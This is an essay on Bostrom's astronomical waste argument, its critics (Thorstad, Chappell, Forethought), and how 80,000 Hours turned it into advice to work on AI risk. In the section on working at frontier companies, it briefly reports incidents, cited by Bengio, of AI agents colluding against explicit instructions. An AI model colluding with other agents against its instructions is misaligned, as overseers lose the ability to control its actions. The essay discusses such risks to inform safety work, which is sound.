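# Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and the case for careers in AI risk

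## What does the astronomical waste argument say, and does its arithmetic hold?

In moral philosophy, astronomical waste means the worthwhile lives that never happen while the resources of space go unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the term in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper in the journal *Utilitas*, for the loss caused by delay. Each year that nobody harnesses the energy of the stars, we lose lives that a more advanced civilisation could have supported. Other writers also use the term for the much larger loss if humanity never expands at all, and Bostrom's conclusion depends on that larger loss. He argued that a utilitarian should care less about reaching the stars quickly than about making sure that somebody eventually gets there.

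Bostrom's main audience was total utilitarians, who hold that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. He compared actions with uncertain results by their expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives.

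### The estimate

Bostrom first estimated how many human minds the matter around us could support. He assumed roughly 10^13 (ten trillion) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took from earlier writing on nanotechnology a figure of 10^42 operations per second for a planet-sized computer powered by one star. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second. All the stars together would then supply 10^13 × 10^42 = 10^55 operations per second, enough to run 10^55 / 10^17 = 10^38 human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay prevents about 10^38 lives. A century has some three billion seconds, so the loss is 10^29 lives per second in round numbers.

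Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a life can use Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, which assumes that 10^10 people could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 lives.

These figures measure capacity and are not forecasts of how many people will live. Bostrom set aside a higher published estimate, 10^46 lives per century, because it depended on a civilisation using all the lost energy by unknown means. He also insisted that it mattered only that the numbers were huge. The multiplication is correct, and several of the exponents could be far off without changing the result of the comparison he went on to make.

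### From speed to safety

Taken alone, the estimate favours haste, because settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives, which no ordinary charity can match. But the delays that people can affect last years or decades, a tiny fraction of a future that might last for billions of years. An existential catastrophe would remove all or most of that future. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

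Simple algebra shows that a small increase in the probability of survival can justify a very long delay. Suppose the future lasts T years if humanity survives, the probability of survival is P, and a precaution raises P by D but causes a delay of d years. The expected future is P × T years without the precaution and (P + D) × (T − d) years with it, so the precaution is better whenever d is less than D × T / (P + D). If T is a billion years and D is one percentage point, the precaution justifies a delay of at least 10 million years, because P + D cannot exceed 1. This is Bostrom's figure. If the chance of survival starts at only 50%, the justified delay nearly doubles. He therefore told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

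The argument depends on several assumptions. Future lives must, on the whole, be worth living. Bostrom thought this a weak assumption, since most people believe it of lives today. Value must add up across people, so that the trillionth happy life counts as much as the first, and benefits must not shrink much just because they come late. Bostrom allowed that these last two assumptions need not hold exactly. Expected value must also be the right guide even when probabilities are tiny.

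The argument also assumes that somebody can change the risk and know in which direction. Critics challenge the second assumption by appealing to cluelessness, which means having no justified way to say whether an action's total consequences are better or worse in expectation than an alternative's. A related worry is unawareness, which means failing to conceive of some possible consequences, or conceiving of them too coarsely to value them. Anyone with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, will deny that it is a loss if potential people never exist. Bostrom offered such readers a weaker conclusion.

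In the main text, Bostrom does not argue for working on AI risk in particular or make any argument about careers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours and others later drew those conclusions.

Ten years later, Bostrom (2013) restated the case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was very much greater, because killing the final 1% would also prevent the rest of human history. Bostrom's more modest lower bound for the number of future lives assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at a time, which gives 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth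 of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation.

For a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers, his figure was 10^52 lives. He gave this a 1% chance of being right and imagined reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The product is 10^30 lives, but he printed 10^20, which understated his result by a factor of ten billion. He summarised the lesson in a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

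This kind of reasoning became one of the main arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the stronger claim that the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of our most important decisions.

### If the danger never passes

All these calculations assume a future of fixed length. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) asked how likely humanity is to survive that long. He accepted total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument and disputed the inputs.

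Existential risk recurs, so a species must survive every century to last ten million of them. If the risk per century is r, its chance of survival is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, r must stay below about two in a million. Many longtermists put existential risk in this century alone at 15 to 20%. So a seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk may require a hundred-thousandfold fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody now alive can influence.

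That is a useful check on Bostrom's phrasing, but it proves less than it seems to. His calculation requires only some chance that the distant centuries will be safe, even if a precaution taken today doesn't make them so.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, covers the case in which extinction risk continues in later centuries. Its basic model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + ..., counting this century, which sums to v / r. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v / r = f × v.

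If the risk per century is constant, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, namely half a century of human life, and removing it altogether gains one century. The potential length of the future makes no difference, because at constant risk humanity will almost certainly die out before most of it. For Bostrom's Earth of a billion people, with the risk held at 20% per century, a cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk is worth about 50 lives, compared with 100 million in his calculation. A one-percentage-point cut also justifies a much shorter delay than he calculated, about six years, because the expected future is five centuries instead of a billion years.

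Assuming that life improves over time adds surprisingly little to the value of reducing risk if the risk is high. Suppose that the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred of ours. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 if it is 0.2%. In the basic model, even a 10% cut in the risk of every century is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20%. In both cases, a higher risk lowers the payoff from the same percentage cut, even though high risk sounds like the best reason to act.

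Background risk matters for the same reason, because protecting the world from one danger is worth less if another will soon destroy it. Thorstad reworked a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed a future of ten billion people for a million years, and one of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per life-year. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 for a permanent cut, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 for a cut that lasts only this century. If the total risk is 1% per century, a permanent cut still costs $18 to $50, and a cut for this century costs $1,800 to $5,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

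His remaining correction is that the number of people a place could hold is a poor guide to how many will live there. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. By contrast, Will MacAskill, a leading longtermist, pictured ten billion people on Earth at a time for another 500 million years, or 5 × 10^16 lives.

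This looks like the weakest of the three corrections. It assumes that today's fertility will persist for millennia, which is a bold forecast, and it barely applies to the version of the argument with the largest numbers, where minds run on computers. Thorstad concedes that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to capacity than human ones.

### The time of perils

The astronomical waste argument is weaker in these models mainly because they assume constant risk. Many of the people most worried about extinction instead hold the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the coming period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves and either learning restraint or perishing.

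If Sagan's picture is right, the cancellation no longer happens, because the extra chance of survival leads to a safe future whose value, V, can be far larger than v / r. When the perils last N centuries, nearly all the gain from a precaution now is f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in multiples of the present century's value, for a risk of 20% per century during the perils. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, the cut would be worth 0.1.

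| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For the argument to hold, the period of high risk must be short, and lasting safety must follow it. If the existential risk were 20% per century for fifty centuries, humanity would have almost no chance of reaching that safety, so it would hardly matter how safe the later period was.

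Thorstad examined three reasons to expect risk to fall so far, so soon, and found none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give little detail on how, and even uniting the largest nations into a single actor would raise the incentive to reduce risk by a factor of twenty at most. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the feared risks come from technology. It also assumes that societies spend optimally on safety, although each would rather let others pay for it. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 for the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

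Thorstad mentions a fourth reason only in a footnote. Advanced AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He sets this aside as too large a question for one paper, which is reasonable in a general paper on extinction but leaves out the possibility that matters most to anyone thinking about AI.

The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, contrasts nuclear war with superintelligent AI. The risk of nuclear war recurs every year, so the cumulative chance of disaster grows. The danger from superintelligent AI may instead be limited to a transition. It could kill everyone, but if people survive, the danger may not persist, and a benign system might then suppress the other risks permanently. Superintelligent AI may also prove impossible to build, in which case the danger never existed.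 The essay gives a 5 to 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that it was a subjective judgement.

### How much credence is enough

A probability of that size would be enough. Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, pointed out that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, whatever they are in the other 99% of cases. Thorstad found the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but that does not rule out a 1% chance. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposed a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first. Together these reduce the expected value by a factor of a hundred, which makes little difference to a number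 like 10^52.

Thorstad's own formula bears them out, up to a point. Keep the population constant, let the perils last two centuries, and let the later risk be one in ten million per century, so that humanity would last a billion years on average. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 160,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario 1% credence should still value the cut at 1,600 centuries. At a credence of one in a million the scenario contributes 0.16 of a century, about as much as the cut would be worth if risk never fell. Below that, the hypothesis stops mattering, unless the safe future is also far more populous than the present. (Bostrom's 10^23 biological people would push the threshold down by another thirteen orders of magnitude.)

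The dispute therefore depends on what probability the time of perils hypothesis deserves. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, denied that 1% is a sensible starting point. The hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is 10 to 20% now, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He did not think it obvious that this conjunction deserves even 10^-15. He argued that most detailed stories about the far future must get tiny probabilities because they exclude one another, and gave the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He added that assigning a modest credence to the fall in risk, then to the vast population, then to a contested theory of rational choice reduces the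 expected value by orders of magnitude each time. Chappell replied under the post that the carols scenario is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils, and that his own point was about how expected value works, with the 1% as an illustration.

Very small credences also give reason to doubt that we should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if, however small the chance of winning, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than a sure good. Under a reckless theory, someone should give up a hundred more years of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer one. The alternatives are also unattractive. One is timidity, the view that past some point no larger prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. The other is to deny that "better than" is transitive.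 Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even people who share the longtermist's values need not maximise expected utility, and may give extra weight to the worse outcomes.

Thorstad and his critics mostly accept the same arithmetic and disagree about how risk and population will change over time, so little of the dispute is about moral mathematics, despite his title. Chappell's reasoning is stronger on that question, and a credence of 10^-15 seems much harder to defend than one of 1%. The carols are an arbitrary story, whereas lasting safety is something most people would want and many would work for.

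The assumption that safety would be permanent is the most doubtful. If one century in every thousand carried a 20% risk, the expected future would shrink from ten million centuries to about five thousand, and the value of today's 10% cut in risk would fall from 160,000 centuries to about 80. That is still far more than a tenth of a century, but it represents far fewer than 10^52 lives. The larger figures hold only if we expect safety never to lapse, or the population to become enormous before the first lapse.

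When applied to AI, the argument also needs a premise that the 2003 version did not. A commenter under the Bentham's Bulldog post noted that it now assumes a technology can be dangerous enough to threaten everyone and, if people handle it well, powerful enough to remove every other threat. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept that premise.

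## How did the argument become advice to work on AI risk?

In *Astronomical stakes*, a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, Bostrom (2015) put his argument directly to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, and named it after the number of hours in an average working life. Its staff first came across this way of thinking through researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

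In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd describes how the organisation changed its priorities. It began with global health, because money and work go much further among the world's poorest people than in rich countries. It then looked at factory farming, where far more animals suffer and far fewer people try to help, and after that at future generations. In 2016 the staff asked what might be the next change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and decided that AI was the most likely candidate. A neural network had just mastered Go much sooner than expected, and many AI researchers were starting to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. Bostrom's argument explained why such a transition would matter so much to later generations, but the belief that AI would bring it about was a separate judgement about technology.

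A year later, 80,000 Hours set out its reasoning in *The case for reducing existential risks* (2017), which by its own account draws heavily on Bostrom's 2013 paper and on unpublished work by Toby Ord. The article compares problems by their scale (how many individuals they affect), neglectedness (how few people already work on them) and solvability (how easily more work would make progress).

The article's discussion of scale begins with the present generation. In a world of ten billion people, a 3% chance of extinction in the next century means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than the diseases of poverty will cause. The article then calls this a huge underestimate because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and quotes Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion people over ten million years. That is a twentieth of Bostrom's modest lower bound and far below his 10^52, but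 it is 50,000 times the present generation. 80,000 Hours said explicitly in 2017 that future generations were the main reason to safeguard civilisation.

### From a risk to a job

Even for someone who accepts all of this, the advice to work in AI safety depends on five more premises: AI accounts for a large share of existential risk, few people are working on that risk, their work can reduce it, one more person would make a difference, and the person being advised would be good at the job. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others.

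80,000 Hours later added Ord's 2020 estimates to its article. Ord put the overall risk of catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at 1 in 10. On those figures, AI accounts for about 60% of the total. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. These are guesses, and the ranking is less secure than it looks. If Ord overestimated the risk from AI by a factor of three and got everything else right, AI would only tie with engineered pandemics.

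The original article had used a cruder method and reached a lower figure, about 4%. Its authors multiplied a 75% chance of human-level machine intelligence within the century by the 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome that AI researchers had given in a survey. They also admitted that people who study these risks usually do so because they think the risks are large, so their estimates are probably too high.

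In 2017 there was strong evidence that AI risk was neglected. The world spent about $10 million a year on AI safety research, by the organisation's estimate, against more than $300 billion on climate change, and only about 20 people did such research full-time. The neglect also had an economic explanation. A country that pays to reduce a global risk gets only a small part of the benefit, about 5% for the United States, and the future people who would gain most have no vote.

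Those figures are now out of date. Todd estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control (making AI systems behave as intended, and containing them if they don't). He gives no total for spending, but Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI. That is twenty times what the whole field spent in 2017, although the money may cover several years.

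In 2017 the authors wrote that they might switch to another problem if the resources for reducing existential risks grew a hundredfold. The number of AI safety researchers alone has grown about fiftyfold. If each doubling of the field brings the same progress, adding one person to 1,000 contributes a fiftieth as much as adding one to 20 did. Todd's chapter partly answers this by pointing out that companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful, while only tens of people work directly on preventing anyone from using it to concentrate power. Neglectedness is therefore still a reason to work on AI, but a much stronger one for some kinds of work than for others.

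There is little evidence for solvability. 80,000 Hours rated existential risks as less solvable than problems in global health, where researchers have decades of data on what works, but argued that scale and neglectedness more than made up for it. Todd concedes that progress on AI risk is hard to measure and that people disagree radically about what to do. He hopes that many small safety improvements will add up, and that developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which he calls "a scary plan". Better evidence may never arrive because, as 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* points out, researchers cannot run randomised trials on the end of the world.

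Whether one more person helps depends partly on which kinds of workers are in short supply. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi that many organisations lack operations staff, such as managers and accountants, and that communications and policy are also short of people. He thought someone with no background in AI could move into such work within a couple of months.

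Taking a job can make a difference even if somebody else would otherwise have taken it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects "somebody else would have done it" as an excuse for harmful work. An employer who makes you an offer probably expects you to do the job better than the next candidate, and a larger supply of talent means that more work gets done. Both points apply to useful work too, but they also show why a new employee shouldn't claim credit for everything the job achieves, since part of it would have happened without them.

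Personal fit can outweigh the ranking of problems. Todd would rather someone took an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem than a mediocre one on the top problem. He thinks a great economist should look for a way to use economics instead of retraining as a biologist.

### The 2017 career sum

80,000 Hours tried to fit most of these premises into one calculation. It supposed that 10,000 talented young people devoted their careers to existential risks and achieved something like a 1% reduction. If that means one percentage point, they would save 1% of ten billion people, or 100 million lives, not counting future generations. That works out to 10,000 lives per career, although the article gives the figure as 1,000.

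The footnotes do not explain the difference. The one for the calculation covers only the alternative of giving money away, where someone who donates $1 million over a lifetime to the Against Malaria Foundation, at $7,500 per life, saves about 130 people. According to another footnote, the authors originally assumed in a neighbouring estimate that $10 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point, at a cost of $100 per life, and later replaced this with a more conservative $100 billion, or $1,000 per life. Perhaps they likewise made the career figure ten times more conservative without changing its inputs.

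The published number would also follow if "1%" meant a hundredth of a 10% total risk. The 10,000 people would then lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and save ten million lives, or 1,000 for each person working on it. With the 3% risk that the article uses elsewhere, the same reading gives 300 lives per person.

Even 300 is more than 130, so on all these readings a career in AI risk saves more lives than donating. Donating would save more if 10,000 careers reduced the risk by less than 0.013 percentage points, which is far below the estimated 1%. The authors had no data from which to derive the 1% and called it an informed guess. The figure for each career is also an average over all 10,000, so it will overstate the effect of the last person to join if the early arrivals do the most useful work.

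Anyone who also counts future generations can accept a far more pessimistic guess about how much their work would reduce the risk. Counting Sagan's 500 trillion people lowers the break-even reduction by a factor of about 50,000. So the astronomical waste argument matters most to people who doubt that they could reduce the risk by much.

### Short timelines and present lives

By 2025, 80,000 Hours was giving a different reason for concentrating on AI. Its staff thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier, and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed. AGI means AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as humans can. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organisation announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival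 of AGI go well. It would publish little on unrelated subjects, though older articles would stay online.

80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible when it first posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The version on its own website kept that wording through January 2026 but now refers to "the next decade". 80,000 Hours still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and gives each period a probability of less than 50%.

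One reader of the forum post objected that a careers service covering many causes, with thirteen years of work behind it, would be hard to replace. The reader added that if AGI really was five years away, the world needed its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member replied that such work remained valuable, and that the organisation was only deciding where its own next efforts would do the most good. That is a reasonable defence, but people whose talents lie elsewhere still lose out.

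The announcement contains no estimate of how many people might live in the future. It still gives doing the most good "over the long term" as the aim, but it argues for the change mainly from how soon advanced AI might arrive. A short timeline makes the work more urgent and means that the victims of a disaster would include most people now alive, but it doesn't increase the number of people who might live in the future.

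Todd uses both kinds of reasoning in his chapter, which he adapted from his 2026 book on careers. He keeps the case for future generations, using the simplified figure of a million generations over the next 100 million years. He also reckons that, even leaving future generations out, making a threat to everyone's life 1% less likely does as much good as saving some 80 million people. That is 1% of the eight billion people now alive, so the figure again requires the risk to fall by a full percentage point. Cutting a 5% risk by a hundredth, to 4.95%, would do as much good as saving four million.

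In a survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at roughly 5%, which Todd thinks is too low. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and puts the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 10 to 20%.

Neel Nanda is his best example of someone who didn't need the larger argument. Nanda was studying mathematics, expected to go into finance or take a master's degree, and was sceptical of longtermism. 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers, who helped him find internships. He came to think that AGI posed a real danger to people alive today, and that he could do something about it whatever he thought of longtermism. In 2023 he joined Google DeepMind, where he now leads a team that studies how AI models work internally. His story is weak evidence of how often 80,000 Hours' advice works, because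 the organisation chose it as a success story, but it shows that someone can take a job in AI safety without accepting longtermism.

80,000 Hours has never made existential risk as absolute a priority as Bostrom did. In *Longtermism*, it denies that only future people matter and accepts there is a good chance that the argument is flawed somewhere. The 2017 article is for readers who want to help others impartially, but it acknowledges that they also care about their own lives, friends and families. The 2025 announcement adds that not everyone should work on AI, even among people trying to maximise the impact of their careers.

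### Why the argument doesn't pick a job

Longtermists disagree about what to aim for. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from MacAskill's Oxford research group Forethought, criticises Bostrom's maxipok rule from a longtermist point of view. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Write P_b and K_b for their values if someone does nothing useful, and P_x and K_x for their values after some action. The gain from the action is then

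(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the value of making survival more likely, and the part after it is the value of making the future better if we survive. Maxipok includes only the first part. The paper gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If K_b is 1, the extra safety adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05. Under maxipok, we should form the world government anyway.

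The same formula can compare two careers. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, lowering it by one percentage point is worth as much as making every future in which humanity survives 1.2% better. Someone who could help bring about that improvement would have as good a longtermist reason to do so as someone who could lower the risk by a point.

Bostrom's rule would work well if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt that they are. A dictator who ruled forever might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might divide up space, with some using their share well and others wasting it, so that the overall result fell somewhere in between. The paper therefore recommends that longtermists also work on the values, institutions and distributions of power that could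 become permanent this century, especially once AGI arrives. Its suggestions include preventing any one company or country from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, and writing renewal requirements into treaties on space or digital minds.

This seems right in principle, but it requires more foresight. Someone trying to improve the future by 1.2% must know which values are better and also make the change last. 80,000 Hours is less confident about such efforts than about preventing extinction, but its current list of problems covers both. The September 2026 menu of its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* includes extreme power concentration and loss of control of AI, and lists space governance and the moral status of digital minds as emerging priorities. The recommended careers range from technical research and computer security to journalism and electoral politics.

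People who agree on working to reduce AI risk still disagree about where to do it. In October 2026 Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, wrote to researchers at the frontier companies, which build the most capable models. He told those who prioritise safety that it was time to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stay. But he wanted them to consider whether they were helping to push humanity towards catastrophe, and to join efforts such as LawZero.

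80,000 Hours says "it's complicated" whether people should work at these companies. Its review recommends considering jobs in safety research, governance and information security, which it thinks can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. It warns against jobs that mainly speed up the development of transformative AI, as it thinks most jobs at these companies do. It also warns that high pay makes it hard to leave, and that colleagues may gradually persuade a newcomer to take the risks less seriously. 80,000 Hours last revised the review substantially in August 2024, before the recent incidents that Bengio cites, in which AI agents colluded against explicit instructions. Its newer page, *What should you do next?*, tells frontier staff that their influence "may disappear soon". It gives examples of people who raised concerns from inside OpenAI and of others who left, including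 Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

This disagreement turns on how a particular job affects the risk, which Bostrom's estimates of the future's size don't measure. An enormous future makes the benefit enormous if a safety researcher inside a company lowers the risk, but it also makes the harm enormous if the researcher mainly helps the company move faster.

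People who share the worry have moved both into and out of AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a funder, where he had led research on how much priority it should give AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Ten months later, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thought competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

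Rob Wiblin's 80,000 Hours article *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) acknowledged that most readers cannot switch to working on AI full-time. Wiblin argued that the public as a whole can probably affect the outcome more than the AI companies can, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster that voters had warned them about. If he is right, someone who accepts every premise about AI risk may do more good by pressuring a government than by changing careers.

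## Does the argument hold if only existing people count?

Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's larger totals are those of people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, nobody is harmed if those people never exist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Derek Parfit expressed the intuition behind such views as the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. This fits much of ordinary morality. A couple who decide against having a child wrong nobody, however happy the child would have been, whereas a doctor who lets a patient die deprives an existing person of further life. It also explains why many people would rather cure the sick than add healthy strangers to the population. The view is not selfish, since it can require equal concern for all eight billion people now alive.

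Person-affecting views run into trouble when we have to choose which person to create. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. Almost everyone thinks she should wait. But the first child would have no complaint, because otherwise that child would never have existed, and on a person-affecting view the second child's happiness isn't in itself a gain. One defender, in the forum discussion *Common sense cases where hypothetical future people matter*, answers that person-affecting views aren't meant to say what is best for new people. That is a reasonable answer about whether to have a child, but it helps much less in choosing which child to have.

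Large policies raise the same difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which sperm meets which egg, so a policy that changes when and with whom people have children will lead to an entirely different population after a few generations. If a government pollutes recklessly and the people of the next century have poor lives that are still worth living, the pollution has made none of them worse off, because a cleaner policy would have led to other people being born instead. Parfit's simpler case, which 80,000 Hours quotes, is broken glass left in a wood that wounds a child a hundred years later. Someone with a person-affecting view can condemn leaving the glass if they count people who will exist anyway, but they will still struggle to condemn the pollution.

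The solutions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include accepting that the reckless choice isn't wrong and arguing that an act can wrong people without making them worse off. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024) separates reasons that require us to act from reasons that only permit it. On this view, the suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it. Pollution that fills later lives with suffering is then wrong even though it makes nobody worse off. These reasons seem less able to explain why the woman should wait if the first child's life would be merely dull.

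Giving up the person-affecting view raises its own problem. If we add up wellbeing, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each are worth less than 200 trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.01 each, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers think almost every credible theory implies some version of it, as the encyclopedia article *Nonidentity problem* notes, so it isn't a decisive reason to prefer the person-affecting view. But Bostrom's argument also relies on adding up wellbeing, so a reader who finds the conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt the value the argument places on trillions of future lives.

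Many people with person-affecting views, including Pummer, still think it is bad to create miserable lives. They therefore have a strong reason to prevent a future in which vast numbers of people or digital minds suffer, even though they see no loss in an empty universe. The size of the future still matters to them, but it gives them a reason to work on how the future goes, not on whether there is one. Without something like Pummer's permitting reason, they would have to count any misery in the future as a reason against having one at all.

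### Bostrom's first answer

Bostrom took up the person-affecting view at the end of his 2003 paper. He first assumed that nobody now alive will live to use the resources of space. Extinction would then cut short about six billion lives by an average of 40 years each, a loss of 240 billion years of life. He put this in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, reducing existential risk becomes a "very important but not completely dominating concern", and which problem to work on depends on what each person is best placed to do.

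Bostrom then argued that some people now alive might survive until humanity spreads through space. Because forecasts of technology have a poor record, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. Such a person might gain billions of subjective years, and a 1% chance of even one billion is ten million years in expectation. If extra centuries of life and greater mental powers don't lose their value as they accumulate, the stakes are therefore astronomical even when only existing people count.

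However, existing people gain those benefits only if they live long enough to reach the stars. A total utilitarian can always put safety before speed, but a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe against the near certainty of dying of old age. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom reached the same conclusion in his 2014 book on superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.

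### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models that trade-off. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes.

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence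 would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit falls to about 33%.

The choice is rarely now or never, so he next lets the risk fall while safety researchers work. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), m1 the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), p the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

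(1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)],

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives the following best delays.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | none | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
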